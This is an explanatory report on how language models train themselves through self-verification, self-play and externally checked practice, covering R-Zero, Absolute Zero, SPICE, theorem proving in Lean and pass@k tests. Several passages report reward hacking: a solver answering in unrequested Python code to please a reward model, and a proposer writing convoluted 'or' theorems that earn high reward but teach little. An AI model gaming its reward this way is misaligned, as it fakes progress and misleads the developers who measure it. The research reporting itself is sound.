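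The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, hardly benefited from judging its own work. Its accuracy rose from 7.8% to 8.4% at the best threshold and fell at the other three. Accuracy rose to 12.5% when true answers were used to judge the work, so the model could learn from good judgements. But it could not make them itself, as its verifier accepted 16 of 50 right answers and 15 of 50 wrong ones.

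The 12-billion-parameter model did much better. It started at 47.5% and reached 51.1% with the basic loop and 52.8% with revision. One round of true answers brought it to 53.6%. Revision suits stronger models because bad criticism can spoil a correct answer. Even for the 4-billion-parameter model, a single revision corrected 27 of 100 answers and spoiled 12.

This near match matters for a capped developer because a 12-billion-parameter model could train on about 14 trillion tokens under MIRI's ceiling. But the result comes from one model and one round on easy puzzles. A second stage with true answers added almost seven points for the 4-billion-parameter model, and Qi and colleagues report no such test for the larger one. Factors other than size also matter. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose only from 17.3% to 19.4% in a closed loop but reached 30.6% with true answers.

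Closed-loop training helped much less on ordinary benchmarks. The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model on 20,000 samples from OpenThoughts3, a collection of reasoning problems. Its score rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on competition mathematics and from 84.5% to 87.4% on word problems with tables, but fell from 89.2% to 89.0% on grade-school mathematics. Doubling the training data added little benefit and lowered some scores. Because the training problems included proofs and open scientific questions, the researchers lacked a complete set of true answers and could not measure how much better a perfect verifier would have done.

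### Models that set their own problems

Qi and colleagues supplied the puzzles. If a model also has to write its own problems, it needs a reward for writing them as well as for solving them, and the reward for writing has to favour problems that are neither trivial nor impossible.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, began with two copies of one pretrained model, a proposer and a solver, and trained them in turn. The solver answers each new mathematics question ten times. If p is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, the proposer's reward is:

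reward = 1 − 2 × |p − 1/2| − repetition penalty

A question earns a reward of 1 if half the solver's attempts agree, but only 0.2 if nine in ten do. A penalty then lowers the reward, though never below zero, by an amount that grows with the number of similarly worded questions in the same batch. After training, the proposer writes 8,000 questions. The solver practises on those where three to seven of its ten attempts agreed, and the most common answer counts as correct.

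Training the proposer is worthwhile. With questions from an untrained proposer, the 4-billion-parameter solver made less than half the improvement. But the gains did not last. These are the average mathematics scores of three Qwen3 models:

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
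| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. The largest model kept improving the longest, but it also got worse in round four. As the questions got harder, the accuracy of the majority answers, measured against GPT-4o's answers, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran the same loop for ten rounds. The 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 46.2 to 49.1 by round three, then fell to 34.6. By round ten, the majority answer was correct for only 2% of the questions that made sense.

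Many questions were invalid because they lacked a necessary condition or contradicted themselves. Li, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol check samples from each round, and the share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. One reason is that a broken question can split the solver's attempts just as a hard one does, so it can receive as high a reward. Huang, Yu and colleagues had expected their filter to remove ambiguous questions, but it made the problem worse, and only 28% of the questions it kept in round five were valid. In a separate test, repairing the invalid questions in a training set raised the solver's final score from 46.5 to 49.9.

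The questions also became repetitive. By round five, three types of problem made up about 60% of a sample, so much of the solver's practice was on those types. The penalty didn't detect this because it grouped questions by wording, which split the most common type into 22 groups.

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. Given a prompt that names a topic, one model acts as both the proposer, which writes questions, and the solver, which answers them. The solver makes four attempts at each question and earns a reward for each one that matches the most common answer. The proposer earns 1 if some but not all of the attempts agree, and 0 otherwise.

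A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters improved from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations. A control run that rewarded only correct formatting reached 82.6% and 55.3%, so better formatting could account for about a fifth of the gain on multiplication and 70% of the gain on linear equations. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues report only the best test score from 100 training steps, so their results don't show when the model peaked or whether it later declined.

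One of their examples shows how a shared error could spread. The proposer generated the problem 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, which equals about 235.7. The solver rounded the division down to 3 and got 235. If most of its attempts had made the same mistake, the vote would have rewarded it and penalised any correct attempt. The researchers acknowledge that nothing inside the loop can correct such an error.

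*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to general instructions. A separate reward model scores the answers, so the loop is not fully closed. The solver is trained to raise its score, and the proposer is trained to lower the solver's average score. The proposer can therefore do well by setting impossible tasks, and after 1,500 iterations it was asking for a complete new programming language in under 1,000 characters.

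The solver also found a shortcut with one reward model, answering most requests in Python code whether or not the user would want any. This raised its score without improving its answers, a problem called reward hacking. The researchers therefore had a frozen copy of the original model rate each instruction and answer for clarity and usefulness, and added this rating to both players' rewards. They say training could then continue more or less indefinitely, but they publish only final results.

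In those results, GPT-4o compared the trained 3-billion-parameter model with its original version. The trained model won 40.6% of the comparisons. Two identical models would each win about a third, because ties count separately. Reinforcement learning on a ready-made set of instructions did about as well, at 40.9%, and self-play after it raised the figure to 43.1%.

### Can developers prevent the decline?

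Li, Huang and colleagues tried to repair R-Zero with a method called R-Quest. They first trained the solver to label faulty questions as invalid, then rejected any question it labeled invalid in more than half of its attempts. To catch repetition, a frozen copy of the base model compared each question with eight others and rejected it if any of them was essentially the same problem. A question has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of passing this check if 10% of the other questions are of the same type, and a 6% chance if 30% are.

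With both checks, the model scored 51.9 after ten rounds, compared with 34.6 for R-Zero. The validity check mattered more, since scores collapsed in later rounds without it. But R-Quest mostly prevented decline in the later rounds. Its best score in the first five was already 51.6, so the next five added only 0.3 points. It also had help from a stronger teacher. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the examples that taught the solver to recognise invalid questions, and some of these examples went back into the training data each round. Teaching with these examples alone raised the score by less than a point, so most of the improvement came from the loop that followed. People could perhaps label such examples instead, but the experiment did not test this.

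A simpler remedy is to stop training before the decline. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) describes a similar rise and collapse in reinforcement learning on code, where stopping early recovered part of the lost accuracy. But a developer needs some problems with known answers to tell when to stop, which amounts to a small outside check.

Another approach is to have several models judge one another, since different models should share fewer errors than two copies of the same one. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, did this with three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters from Google, Meta and Alibaba. The models answer a question in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer serves as the group's. For each of the other models, the method calculates how much its own answer raises the probability it gives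 to the group's answer:

r = ln p(group's answer | question and own answer) − ln p(group's answer | question)

Each model then trains on its own answer with a weight of 1 / (1 + e^(r/3)). The weight is 0.5 if r is 0 and 0.12 if r is 6, so a model changes less when its answer already supports the group's. This rule is odd because, as published, it makes a model's own answer more probable, and does so most strongly when that answer supports the group's least.

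The method still raised average accuracy by 2.2 to 4.3 points on three sets of mathematics problems, but the gains levelled off as training continued. Peer judging also does not protect against a mistake that all the models share.

Peer judging may be more useful for comparing models than for training them. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) used a related method to score Llama 3.1 models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, with a 7-billion-parameter model as the only expert. The larger models received higher average scores across 85 subject areas, so a judge may not need to be as capable as the models it ranks.

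A small amount of human data can make the problems a model generates more varied. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had models write 1,000 requests each and estimated how many distinct kinds of request each set contained. Without examples, the two most varied models produced the equivalent of 11 and 12 kinds. Prompting with a pool of 175 seed instructions raised the figure to 29 under the best method. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds human data to R-Zero's loop by showing the proposer a few human examples and training the solver on both human and generated problems.

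The second way is to supply some true answers. Huang, Yu and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on human-labelled mathematics problems alone, and it scored 49.0, almost the same as R-Zero's best without any labels. Training on the labelled problems after two rounds of R-Zero gave 51.3, but after three rounds it gave only 49.6. The human answers therefore still helped after R-Zero, but running R-Zero for too long reduced their value.

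A model that starts with some labelled problems can also stop improving after a few rounds. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) proposes EasyRL, a method that starts with labels for a small share of the problems and lets the model label the rest. Yu, Mou and colleagues tested it on two mathematics models. The smaller model's score rose from 37.1 to 40.3 by the third round and the larger one's from 45.3 to 50.6, but further rounds added little or lowered the scores. They attribute this to accumulated errors in the models' own labels.

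### Writing, advice and other work without checkable answers

Majority voting doesn't work for essays and most advice because they are too hard to compare. Huang, Yu and colleagues say their method does not suit creative writing or dialogue. Yu, Mou and colleagues surveyed research on self-play and found that most studies involved tasks with checkable answers.

For other work, the reward has to come from a judge's opinion, which superficial features can sway. Yu, Mou and colleagues tested this with 150 examples, chosen because length, formatting or a confident tone might mislead a judge. GPT-5.1 preferred the better answer in 54% of them and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 36%, where guessing would give 50%. With a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, they reached 75%. The judges would probably do better on ordinary answers, but training a solver to please a judge tends to produce misleading answers like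 these.

A rubric written by people works much like the principles in constitutional AI, but the model still has to judge whether each answer meets the criteria. *J-Zero* (2026) also trains the judge, together with the proposer and the solver, using predefined pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Chen, Wang and Qu describe a test in which nine models revised their own literary translations in seven language pairs. Revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and did less to make the translations faithful to the original. The models did not train on these revisions, but doing so repeatedly might well make their translations smoother without making them more accurate.

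Kuba, Gu and colleagues tested self-play on tasks closer to everyday advice. When they added it after ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3% on a set of open-ended conversational questions, but the win rate fell on another set typical of what people ask chatbots. The researchers think the proposer's instructions were too orderly to prepare the solver for real users. GPT-4o judged the answers on both sets, so even the improvement may partly reflect a style that AI judges score highly.

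## How far does practice go when something outside the model checks the answers?

Closed loops mostly stopped improving after a few rounds because the models trained on their own mistaken judgements. An outside check removes most of those mistakes. In board games, where the check is perfect, programs have practised against themselves until they played better than any human. Language models have also gained a lot from checked practice, but continually finding useful problems for them has proved almost as hard as checking their answers.

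### Why self-play worked in board games

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. Later that year, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with AlphaZero.

AlphaZero's network, which learns to predict its own search's choices and the winner of each game, starts with random parameters. Let p be the probability it gives to a move, and π the share of the search's tries that the move receives. Let v be the network's estimate of the result, and z the actual result: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, training minimises:

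(z − v)² − Σ π × ln(p)

The first term is the error in predicting the result, and the second is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after about four hours of training. In a match of 100 games, the fully trained version won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. The four-hour figure understates how much computing power the training used, because 5,000 of Google's AI chips were generating games during that time.

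Three features of board games made this possible. The rules are exact, so a program can play millions of games without people, and every position it reaches could occur in a real game. The winner is clear, so if the network overrates a position, the results of later games correct it. And the opponent always plays at the program's own level, because both sides use the same network. This matters because a player learns little from opponents who are much stronger or much weaker. AlphaGo Zero generated its games with the best version so far, and replaced it only when a new version won more than 55% of the games between them. AlphaZero dropped this test and always played against its latest version.

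Language models can practise with the first two features in some subjects. A Python interpreter follows exact rules, and a proof checker either accepts a proof or rejects it. The third feature is harder to reproduce. A chess opponent can make the game harder only by playing well, but someone who sets mathematics problems can also make them harder by writing ones that are long, confusing or pointless.

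Self-play in board games also produced very narrow skill. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

### Practising on problems with known answers

The simplest way to apply this to language models is to leave out the proposer and use a large stock of existing problems. DeepSeek did this with R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1. It used reinforcement learning on math, programming and logic problems to train DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had been pretrained but not fine-tuned.

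In each training step described in *DeepSeek-R1*, the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. A simple program compared final answers with the known ones, and a compiler ran the model's code on test cases. A second reward encouraged the model to mark where its reasoning ended and its answer began. The algorithm then scored each attempt against the other 15 at the same question, as in the name-matching example at the start. To keep each update small, the algorithm gave no further benefit for changing a token's probability beyond a set ratio, and it penalized the model for drifting from a reference copy. The researchers replaced that copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could still change a great deal over the run.

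R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. This training included no worked solutions. The model learned to write much longer solutions, in which it went back over earlier steps and tried other approaches. Some of the improvement came from allowing longer answers, since scores jumped at step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens.

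DeepSeek had a different experience with rewards from judge models. In the last stage of training R1, it used reward models to score general helpfulness, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on these scores could lead to reward hacking. It avoided reward models entirely for reasoning problems. The tasks differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it fits the evidence from closed loops.

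Training against an outside check improved only what the check measured. R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and switched between English and Chinese, and the model remained limited at writing and at answering open-ended questions. An accurate check also doesn't guarantee stable training. Chen, Wang and Qu note that the rise and collapse seen earlier in training on code can happen even with a genuine pass-or-fail reward.

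Practice can also run short of problems. R1-Zero went through its training problems about 1.6 times, which implies it had roughly 208,000 of them. As a model improves, it solves more of its problems on every attempt and learns nothing further from those. Someone then has to write harder ones with reliable answers. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) cites one project in which creating tasks for AI agents took five months of human effort.

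### Letting the model set the problems

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model write and solve its own problems, and used a Python interpreter to establish the answers. As proposer, the model writes a short program and an input. The interpreter runs the program and records the output. As solver, the model must predict the output, find an input that produces it, or reconstruct the program from examples. Liu, Qi and colleagues measured learnable structure in these three kinds of task.

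The interpreter also tests the problems. It rejects programs that crash, use packages that could damage the system, or give different outputs when run twice. When the solver has to find an input, the interpreter runs the program on that input and checks the output rather than comparing the input with the original, because several inputs may produce the same output. When the solver has to reconstruct a program, it gets only half the examples, and the interpreter tests its program on the other half.

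The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. If s is the share of its attempts that succeed, the proposer earns:

reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

The proposer gets the highest reward for problems that the solver solves only occasionally. The loop needed no human-written problems and started from a single program that returns its input unchanged.

The table shows average scores before and after training on three programming tests and six mathematics tests. The first three models are versions of Qwen2.5 specialised in programming.

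| Model | Programming | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |

All the practice was in programming, yet mathematics improved more, at least in the Qwen models. A language model, unlike AlphaZero's networks, can evidently carry what it practises in one field into another. But the programming models began with unusually low scores in mathematics. Alibaba's ordinary instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters already scored 37.0 in mathematics, so standard post-training could have produced much of the rise to 39.1. The overall score of 50.4 is still higher than the 48.6 of the best comparable model trained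 on human-written problems.

On tasks like those it practised, the smallest Qwen model levelled off at around 200 training steps, while the two larger ones kept improving.

A Python interpreter cannot check answers to questions about history or biology. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) took the answers from documents instead. The proposer received passages from 20,000 web documents and wrote questions whose answers appeared in them. The solver, which was the same model, had to answer without seeing the passage, so the proposer had information that the solver lacked.

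The proposer's reward depends on how evenly the solver's eight attempts divide between right and wrong. If s is again the share that succeed, and V = s × (1 − s), the reward is:

reward = exp(−(V − 0.25)² / 0.02)

The proposer's reward is 1 if half of the solver's attempts succeed, 0.37 if seven out of eight do, and 0.04 if they all do. Given a passage on the sizes and distances of the Sun and Moon, an early version of the proposer asked for the Moon's diameter. A later version invented a planet whose moon produces perfect eclipses and asked how far away the planet's star was, which the solver had to work out from the ratio of the star's diameter to the moon's.

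Liu, Jin and colleagues compared their method with R-Zero, the closed loop described earlier, and with Absolute Zero. They also tested a stronger but frozen proposer, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. These are average scores on 11 tests of mathematics and general reasoning:

| Starting model | Start | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Stronger frozen proposer | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
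| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE did best with all four models. A proposer that adapted to the solver was more useful than a much larger one that did not, which is encouraging for developers without a stronger teacher. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.9 with documents and 40.7 in a separate run without them. SPICE also scored 40.7 with Absolute Zero's reward in place of its own, so the choice of reward mattered about as much as the documents.

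The check is weaker than a Python interpreter, though, because it relies on the proposer's reading of the passage. If that reading is wrong, the solver earns a reward for repeating the mistake.

R-Zero had no outside check, yet it did almost as well as Absolute Zero in these tests, and slightly better with the largest OctoThinker model. An interpreter therefore gave little advantage early in training, when closed loops also improve. Its main benefit should appear in longer runs, after closed loops have started to decline.

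### A long run on theorem proving

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, tested a method called Self-Guided Self-Play over a much longer run. They chose 3,323 theorems, from school to undergraduate level, and tried to prove as many as possible with a 7-billion-parameter model. The model wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

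Lean was the verifier, and three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B filled the other roles. Besides a proposer and a solver, there was a guide, which judged whether the proposer's theorems were worth practising on. Each round had four steps:

1. For every theorem the solver had not yet proved, the proposer wrote one related theorem that was meant to be easier.
2. The solver made eight attempts at each original theorem and each new one, and Lean checked them.
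3. The solver trained on its correct proofs, but only for theorems it had proved in at most half its attempts.
4. The guide rated the new theorems, and the proposer trained on a reward that combined this rating with difficulty.

The proposer's reward was:

reward = difficulty × rating

Difficulty is 1 − s, where s is the share of successful attempts. It is set to zero if every attempt fails or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in that round. The guide's rating is:

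rating = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance (0 to 5) measures how useful the new theorem would be for proving the original one. Complexity (0 to 4) measures how tangled the conclusion is. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem includes unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. If complexity is 3 or 4, the whole rating becomes zero.

Suppose the solver proves a new theorem in two of eight attempts, so its difficulty is 0.75. If the guide gives it 4 for relevance, 1 for complexity and 0 for redundancy, its rating is 6 and its reward is 4.5, out of a possible 7. An equally difficult theorem with a badly tangled conclusion gets no reward.

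The main run lasted about 200 rounds and generated more than 6 billion tokens. Over that run, the model proved more of the 3,323 theorems than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model nearly 100 times its size, did with four attempts per theorem (pass@4).

The small model had about 1,600 attempts at each theorem over 200 rounds, and a theorem counted as solved if any of them succeeded. The result therefore shows that a small model with a reliable checker and a great deal of practice can solve problems that a much larger model misses in a few attempts. It does not show that the small model had become better at mathematics than the larger one.

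Self-play also did better than sampling many attempts from the untrained model, so repeated luck does not explain the whole gain. The share of theorems the solver could prove within eight attempts rose steadily too. Nobody gave it the proofs, so it could not have memorised them. However, all these results are for theorems the model practised on, so they do not show how much better it became at new ones.

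Bailey and colleagues also estimated where progress would end. They fitted this curve to the share of theorems solved after C attempts:

solved(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the share solved at the start, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. M is the number of attempts at which the model is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how quickly the curve rises. The fitted ceiling for Self-Guided Self-Play was 67.1%, which would leave nearly 1,100 theorems unproved however long the run continued. This was 7% higher than the ceiling for plain reinforcement learning on the original theorems, and self-play passed that lower ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds.

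This type of curve always has a ceiling, so fitting it cannot show whether progress might continue without one. The ceiling also depends on the set of theorems. Software had translated many of them from ordinary mathematics into Lean, sometimes wrongly, and the researchers could not be sure they had removed every false one, so some of the remaining third may be impossible to prove.

Plain reinforcement learning never solved 1,346 of the theorems. Self-Guided Self-Play solved almost 10% of these, or about 130. It made steady progress on them from early in the run, which suggests that the easier theorems helped the solver prove ones that had previously earned it no reward.

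But comparing 10% with zero exaggerates the difference. Self-play had 8 million attempts in total, while plain reinforcement learning had 4 million. The researchers also selected these theorems because one run of plain reinforcement learning had failed on them, so a second run would probably have solved a few by chance.

### How proposers degenerate

Bailey and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

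| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full method | Fitted ceiling of 67.1% |
| No guide | Fitted ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer, no guide | Worse than a trained proposer without a guide, but better than plain reinforcement learning |
| No guide, and proposer not shown unsolved theorems | No better than plain reinforcement learning |

Showing the proposer an unsolved theorem mattered most. Without one, it still produced many theorems that were difficult but possible for the solver, but practising on them did not help the solver prove the original theorems. So difficulty alone is a poor measure of which theorems are worth practising on.

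The guide had a smaller effect, a 1.6-point difference in the ceiling. That difference is weak evidence, because the ceiling varied by about 1.1 points when the researchers refitted the curve to random halves of the data. But the version with the guide was ahead throughout training and produced clearly better problems.

Without the guide, the proposer eventually learned to write long conclusions made of several statements joined by "or". More than 80% of its theorems took this form, compared with fewer than 10% of the originals, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long. For one unsolved theorem about the sides of a triangle, the full method produced a version that assumed an order for the side lengths, which is a useful case to prove first, while the method without a guide produced a convoluted set of alternatives. Such statements can be hard to prove without containing any new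 mathematical idea, so they earned a high reward but the solver learned little from them. Without the guide, the proposer produced far more usable training problems, but the solver solved fewer of the original theorems.

Lean could not prevent this, because a proof checker tests only whether a proof is correct, not whether the theorem was worth proving. The proposer was reward hacking, which can happen even when every answer in the training data is right.

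The guide partly restores the closed loop, because a copy of the model judges the problems. But its mistakes do less harm than a verifier's, since a mistaken rating wastes practice without teaching the solver a false proof. The guide also depended on human judgement, because the researchers read the problems from a long test run and rewrote its instructions to penalise the flaws they found. They expect the hardest problems to require a guide that learns too.

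Freezing the proposer avoids degeneration, but it also limits the supply of useful problems, which fell as the solver learned to handle everything the frozen proposer tended to write. According to Bailey and colleagues, AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for olympiad-level proofs, uses a frozen Gemini model as its proposer when it practises for a particular problem. A large general model may offer more variety than a 7-billion-parameter one, so the experiment does not show that AlphaProof has the same weakness.

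The solver can also cause the proposer to fail. Bailey and colleagues tried CISPO, which, like DeepSeek's algorithm, scores each attempt against others at the same problem. The solver's attempts soon became almost identical, so it proved a given theorem either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning. Training the solver only on correct proofs of harder theorems kept its attempts varied enough for both to improve.

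### Why provable theorems can multiply without much progress

*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) analyses when this kind of loop can keep expanding. It treats all theorems as points in an infinite network, where two theorems are linked if every model of a given type would succeed about equally often on both. A model that can prove one theorem can therefore probably prove its neighbours, and the proposer moves outward along the links.

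The result depends on how well connected the network is. For any finite set of theorems A, they assume:

κ × (links leading out of A) ≥ (total link ends in A)

Here κ is a fixed number. If κ is 10, at least a tenth of the link ends in any set belong to links that lead outside it. So however much the model has learned, many new theorems are always within reach. Two other assumptions are that the proposer can find a theorem's neighbours efficiently, and that a model trained on a sample of theorems can prove most others of the same kind.

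Under these assumptions, the number of theorems the model can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds. For example, if that number grew by 10% each round, 1,000 theorems would become about 117,000 after 50 rounds.

That sounds very different from the flattening curve in the Stanford experiment because the two measure different things. Bailey and colleagues counted progress on a fixed list of theorems, while Chen and Li count every provable theorem, including endless small variations. A model that learns to add longer and longer numbers proves more and more theorems without learning much mathematics. Similarly, the proposer that never saw the unsolved theorems produced plenty of new provable statements but no progress on the list.

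Chen and Li therefore propose a second measure, which counts the theorems within a few links of those the model can prove. If two models each prove six theorems, but one model's all lie in the same cluster and the other's are spread over two, the second model is close to many more new theorems. They describe a proposer that would choose problems to increase this kind of variety. It would perform part of the guide's role, but it still would not account for which theorems people care about.

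The connection assumption may also fail for real mathematics. If two fields have only a few links between them, a proposer moving at random could spend a very long time in one before reaching the other. Starting from a chosen unsolved theorem may have helped so much because it gives the proposer a target.

### Practice beyond mathematics

Theorem proving is unusually convenient because any statement written in Lean comes with a perfect checker. In most other work, the proposer must supply both the problem and the check. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a model write whole practice environments as Python programs. An environment is a small simulated world, such as a word-guessing game or a customer database, in which the solver acts step by step. The program tracks what has happened and scores the result.

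For each environment, the proposer also writes a hint that gives useful advice but not the answer. The solver plays 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it, and part of the proposer's reward is:

average score with the hint − average score without it

If the solver averages 0.65 with the hint and 0.30 without, the difference is 0.35. If a task is trivial or impossible, the hint makes no difference, so this part of the reward is zero. The rest of the reward favours environments the solver wins 40% to 60% of the time. The proposer also receives a fresh human-written document each round and a record of earlier environments that worked well.

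Liu, Yu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on games of this kind and compared them with copies trained on a set of hand-built environments. These are average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science, programming and puzzles:

| Model | Start | Hand-built environments | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 38.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| 8 billion | 49.8 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| 30 billion | 50.2 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

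Most of the improvement was on puzzles, which resemble the training games. The largest model's score also rose from 70.4 to 75.8 on science questions, but only from 73.5 to 74.4 on AIME 2026. In a second experiment, the model wrote simulated office tools and multi-step tasks that used them. Its score on ACEBench-Agent, a separate test of tool use, rose from 62.0 to 75.9.

These environments check answers less reliably than Lean does. Python carries out the scoring rules exactly, but the model wrote the rules, and a mistake in them could reward the wrong behaviour. Chen, Wang and Qu rank checks from most to least reliable: proof checkers, running code, judges trained to score answers, and a model's own confidence. In the papers they surveyed, self-improvement tended to be stronger when the check was more reliable.

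Some practical fields have checks near the top of this ranking. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), a model turns planning problems into equations, and standard optimisation software checks the work. *Explorer-Zero* checks whether an agent has left its environment in the required state.

SPADE's proposer degenerated too when Liu, Yu and colleagues removed the documents. It once wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. By their measure of variety, 100 of its environments amounted to about 4 distinct ones, compared with 68 when it had documents. The 30-billion-parameter model then reached only 53.5 at its best, and its scores peaked early and then declined. Without the record of earlier environments, the model reached 53.2. Without that record or any training for the proposer, it fell to 40.5, well below where it had started.

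They also replaced the proposer with GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, which wrote all its environments in advance from the same kind of documents. The solver improved only to 53.0, a gain about a third as large as the one it made with its own environments. GPT-5.5 could not adjust its tasks as the solver improved and had no record of which ones had worked, so this does not show that it was the worse designer. But the result agrees with SPICE, where a larger frozen proposer also did worse than one that learned alongside the solver.

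## Does this training add new abilities or bring out existing ones?

A model that practises against an outside check gets better at the work it practises, but the source of the improvement is less clear. Training might teach the model to solve problems it could not solve before, or it might only make the model reliable at problems it already solved occasionally, as in the "sharpening" account of closed loops. If it only makes the model more reliable, pretraining would already have set the limit on what self-training could achieve. Pretraining usually takes most of the computation, so a compute cap would then limit self-training too.

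The evidence is mixed. In mathematics and programming, where pretrained models are already fairly good, reinforcement learning has mostly made existing abilities more reliable. On some tasks where the starting model rarely succeeds, it has greatly increased the number of problems the model can solve.

### How pass@k tests the difference

Researchers compare a model before reinforcement learning, usually called the base model, with the same model afterward by giving each version many attempts at every problem. Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems in a single attempt, while pass@k with a large k measures how many problems it can solve at least once in k attempts.

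Suppose a base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 80 problems in a set of 100, and no chance of solving the other 20. After training, it has a 50% chance per attempt on each of 60 problems and no chance on the other 40.

| Attempts per problem | Solved by base model | Solved by trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 30% |
| 8 | 27% | 60% |
| 32 | 65% | 60% |
| 128 | 80% | 60% |

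With one attempt per problem, the trained model is far ahead of the base model. The base model overtakes it at 28 attempts, because training made 60 problems much easier but left the model unable to solve 20 others. If training had added new abilities and lost none, the trained model would have stayed ahead however many attempts each model got.

To reduce the effect of chance, researchers draw n attempts at each problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random k of them would include a correct one:

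pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct attempts out of 10, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model gives every token some probability, so it could in principle write any answer. If 1,024 attempts all fail, the model's success rate is probably below about 1 in 340, but not exactly zero. The test therefore shows what a model can do in a given number of attempts, without proving that an ability is absent.

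### Base models that overtake trained ones

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. k went up to 128 on large problem sets and up to 1,024 on small ones such as AIME 2024. The trained models did better at small k, but the base models caught up and passed them, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva problem set, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

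They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it at several points along the way, on those problems and on 821 new ones of the same kind:

| Training steps | Practised problems, pass@1 | Practised problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
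| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Pass@256 fell steadily, though by only 3 to 5 points. After step 150, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the 2,000 training problems but by only 3 on new ones, which suggests that much of the later training fitted the model to those 2,000. Pass@256 might fall less in a run with far more problems. DeepSeek had about a hundred times as many for R1-Zero.

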